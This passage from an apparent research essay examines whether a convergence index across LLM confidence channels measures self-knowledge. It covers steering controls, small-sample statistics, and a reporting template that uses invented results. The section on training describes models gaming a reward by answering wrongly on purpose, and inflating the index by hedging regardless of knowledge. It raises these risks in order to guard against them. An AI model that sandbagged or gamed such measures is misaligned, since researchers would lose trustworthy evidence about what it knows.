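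Steering can also change more than confidence. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, found a direction that distinguished prompts calling the model a mathematical expert from prompts calling it a small model that often makes mistakes. Steering Qwen3 14B along this direction raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 25% to 44%. Higher bets would then be justified, so the channels could move together at least partly because the answers improved. Li and colleagues could also read the intended level of the audience from the activations, but steering it hardly affected the model's behaviour. A probe may therefore detect information that the other channels never use.

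Two controls help rule out general disruption. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* replaced activations from one question with those from another. It compared swaps between high- and low-confidence questions with swaps between questions of similar confidence, which disturb the model without changing its level of confidence. Singh and colleagues tested whether models could detect changes to their activations, and added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model toward a concept. Four open models often wrongly reported these prompts as changes to their activations, so their reports may be responses to anything unusual, whatever its source. A steering test for channels should include random directions of the same size and trials in which only the prompt encourages confidence.

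The test fails if some channels don't move, or move the wrong way, while the controls have no effect. Passing it would show that the channels share a cause, but not that this cause is accurate. If steering makes a model more confident on random items, all five channels may shift together and raise the index, even though the model's confidence now separates right answers from wrong ones less well.

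### When a composite score hides the result

Oliveira found no reliable relationship between an average over four of the five tasks and published MMLU scores. The rank correlation was 0.643, but with only eight models its 95% interval ran from −0.11 to 0.93. By the same calculation, a correlation across eight models must exceed about 0.70 for its interval to exclude zero. Even an observed correlation of 0.3 needs 44 models to meet that standard, so detecting a true correlation of 0.3 would take far more than eight. The MCI has published values for eight models, so correlating it with an outside measure would have the same problem.

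MMLU is also a poor criterion for self-knowledge, because it measures accuracy. A high correlation with MMLU might only show that more accurate models do better on confidence tasks. A suitable criterion would be how many errors a model avoids when it can decline questions, compared with other models of similar accuracy.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's average of 70 also hid a large difference between two confidence tasks. It had the best score of the eight models on one (88 out of 100) and the worst on the other (41). On the second task, it stated 100% confidence for 11 of 12 answers and 95% for the remaining one, although the program marked only eight as correct. The 47-point gap is hard to interpret because one score comes from a correlation and the other from a Brier score with penalties for nearly constant confidence. But the replies clearly show that its confidence was nearly constant, which can't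 be seen from the average.

Oliveira's tasks had reliability problems too. None met both criteria that Oliveira had set for agreement between human participants' results, and two include no question about confidence. Averaging across the tasks could not fix these problems. Either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.6 came first, depending on whether the average included a task still under development.

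### Training models to agree

A high index is weaker evidence of self-knowledge if the model was trained to raise it. The MCI formula doesn't use the correct answers, so a model could reach an index close to 1 by betting less, skipping more and hedging more on longer questions, regardless of what it knows. Training stated confidence to match the consensus among sampled answers has a milder version of this problem, because the training itself makes two channels agree.

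Park and colleagues trained models to match a yes/no report of whether they know an answer to whether they then answer correctly. Their method makes many slightly altered copies of a model, scores each copy, and moves the weights toward the better ones. They found that rewarding only the match invites cheating, because a model can answer wrongly on purpose and always claim ignorance. So they also reward correct answers:

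reward = C + A,

where C is 1 for a right answer and A is 1 when the report matches the result. A model that always claims ignorance now gets 1 point per question whether it answers correctly or not. Deliberate mistakes no longer pay, though they also cost such a model nothing. A model that recognizes what it knows can get up to 2 points on the questions it answers correctly.

With this reward, Qwen2.5 3B's *d*′, which measures how well the reports separate right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.29 to 1.02, and its accuracy rose from 36% to 51%. Accuracy improved along with *d*′ in four of the five models, whereas deliberate mistakes would have lowered it. These gains are evidence of better discrimination because the reward used the answer key, and a reward for agreement alone would not provide that evidence.

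The safest check after training is to test the model with an elicitation method that the training did not use. Park and colleagues included a prompt that let the model answer "I don't know", which the training had not included. For a convergence index, a researcher could train on the bet and the opt-out, then test on hedging and the choice of task with questions on new subjects. If the index rises only for the trained pair, the model has learned to make those two replies match.

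### A reporting template

The following template uses invented results for one model. The last column gives the outcome that would count against the index.

| What to report | Worked example | Outcome that counts against the index |
|---|---|---|
| Items and usable replies | 1,200 items; 1,140 with all five signals | Results change when missing replies get other plausible values |
| Reliability across four wordings | 0.52 to 0.70, mean 0.60 | Values too low for a clearly positive index |
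| Index, interval and range of the ten correlations | 0.30 (0.27 to 0.33); from 0.12 to 0.51 | An interval that includes zero, or separate groups of channels |
| Simulated respondents, using the same prompts and scoring | Self-knower 0.55, difficulty judge 0.54, cautious 0.49, random 0.00 | The self-knower does not stand out |
| Index after controlling for difficulty | 0.12 | A value near zero |
| Excess over channels from six other models | 0.30 − 0.22 = 0.08 (0.05 to 0.11) | An interval that includes zero |
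| Matrix for the bet, the opt-out and the choice of task | Same model asked about 0.41, different models 0.36 | No difference |
| AUROC on held-out items | Difficulty 0.72; with the best channel 0.75; with all channels 0.75 | No gain from the additional channels |
| Change after teaching 200 invented facts | Bet, opt-out and choice of task respond; hedging and tool use do not | Some channels do not respond |
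| Training history | No known training on these prompts | Training that rewarded agreement between the channels |

A researcher with these results could write, "The model's channels agree more than chance would explain, mostly about which questions are hard for every model. A small part of the agreement is specific to this model. The best single channel slightly improves predictions of the model's errors, but the other four add nothing, and two of those four did not change when the model learned new facts. The index of 0.30 should not be used as a measure of self-knowledge."
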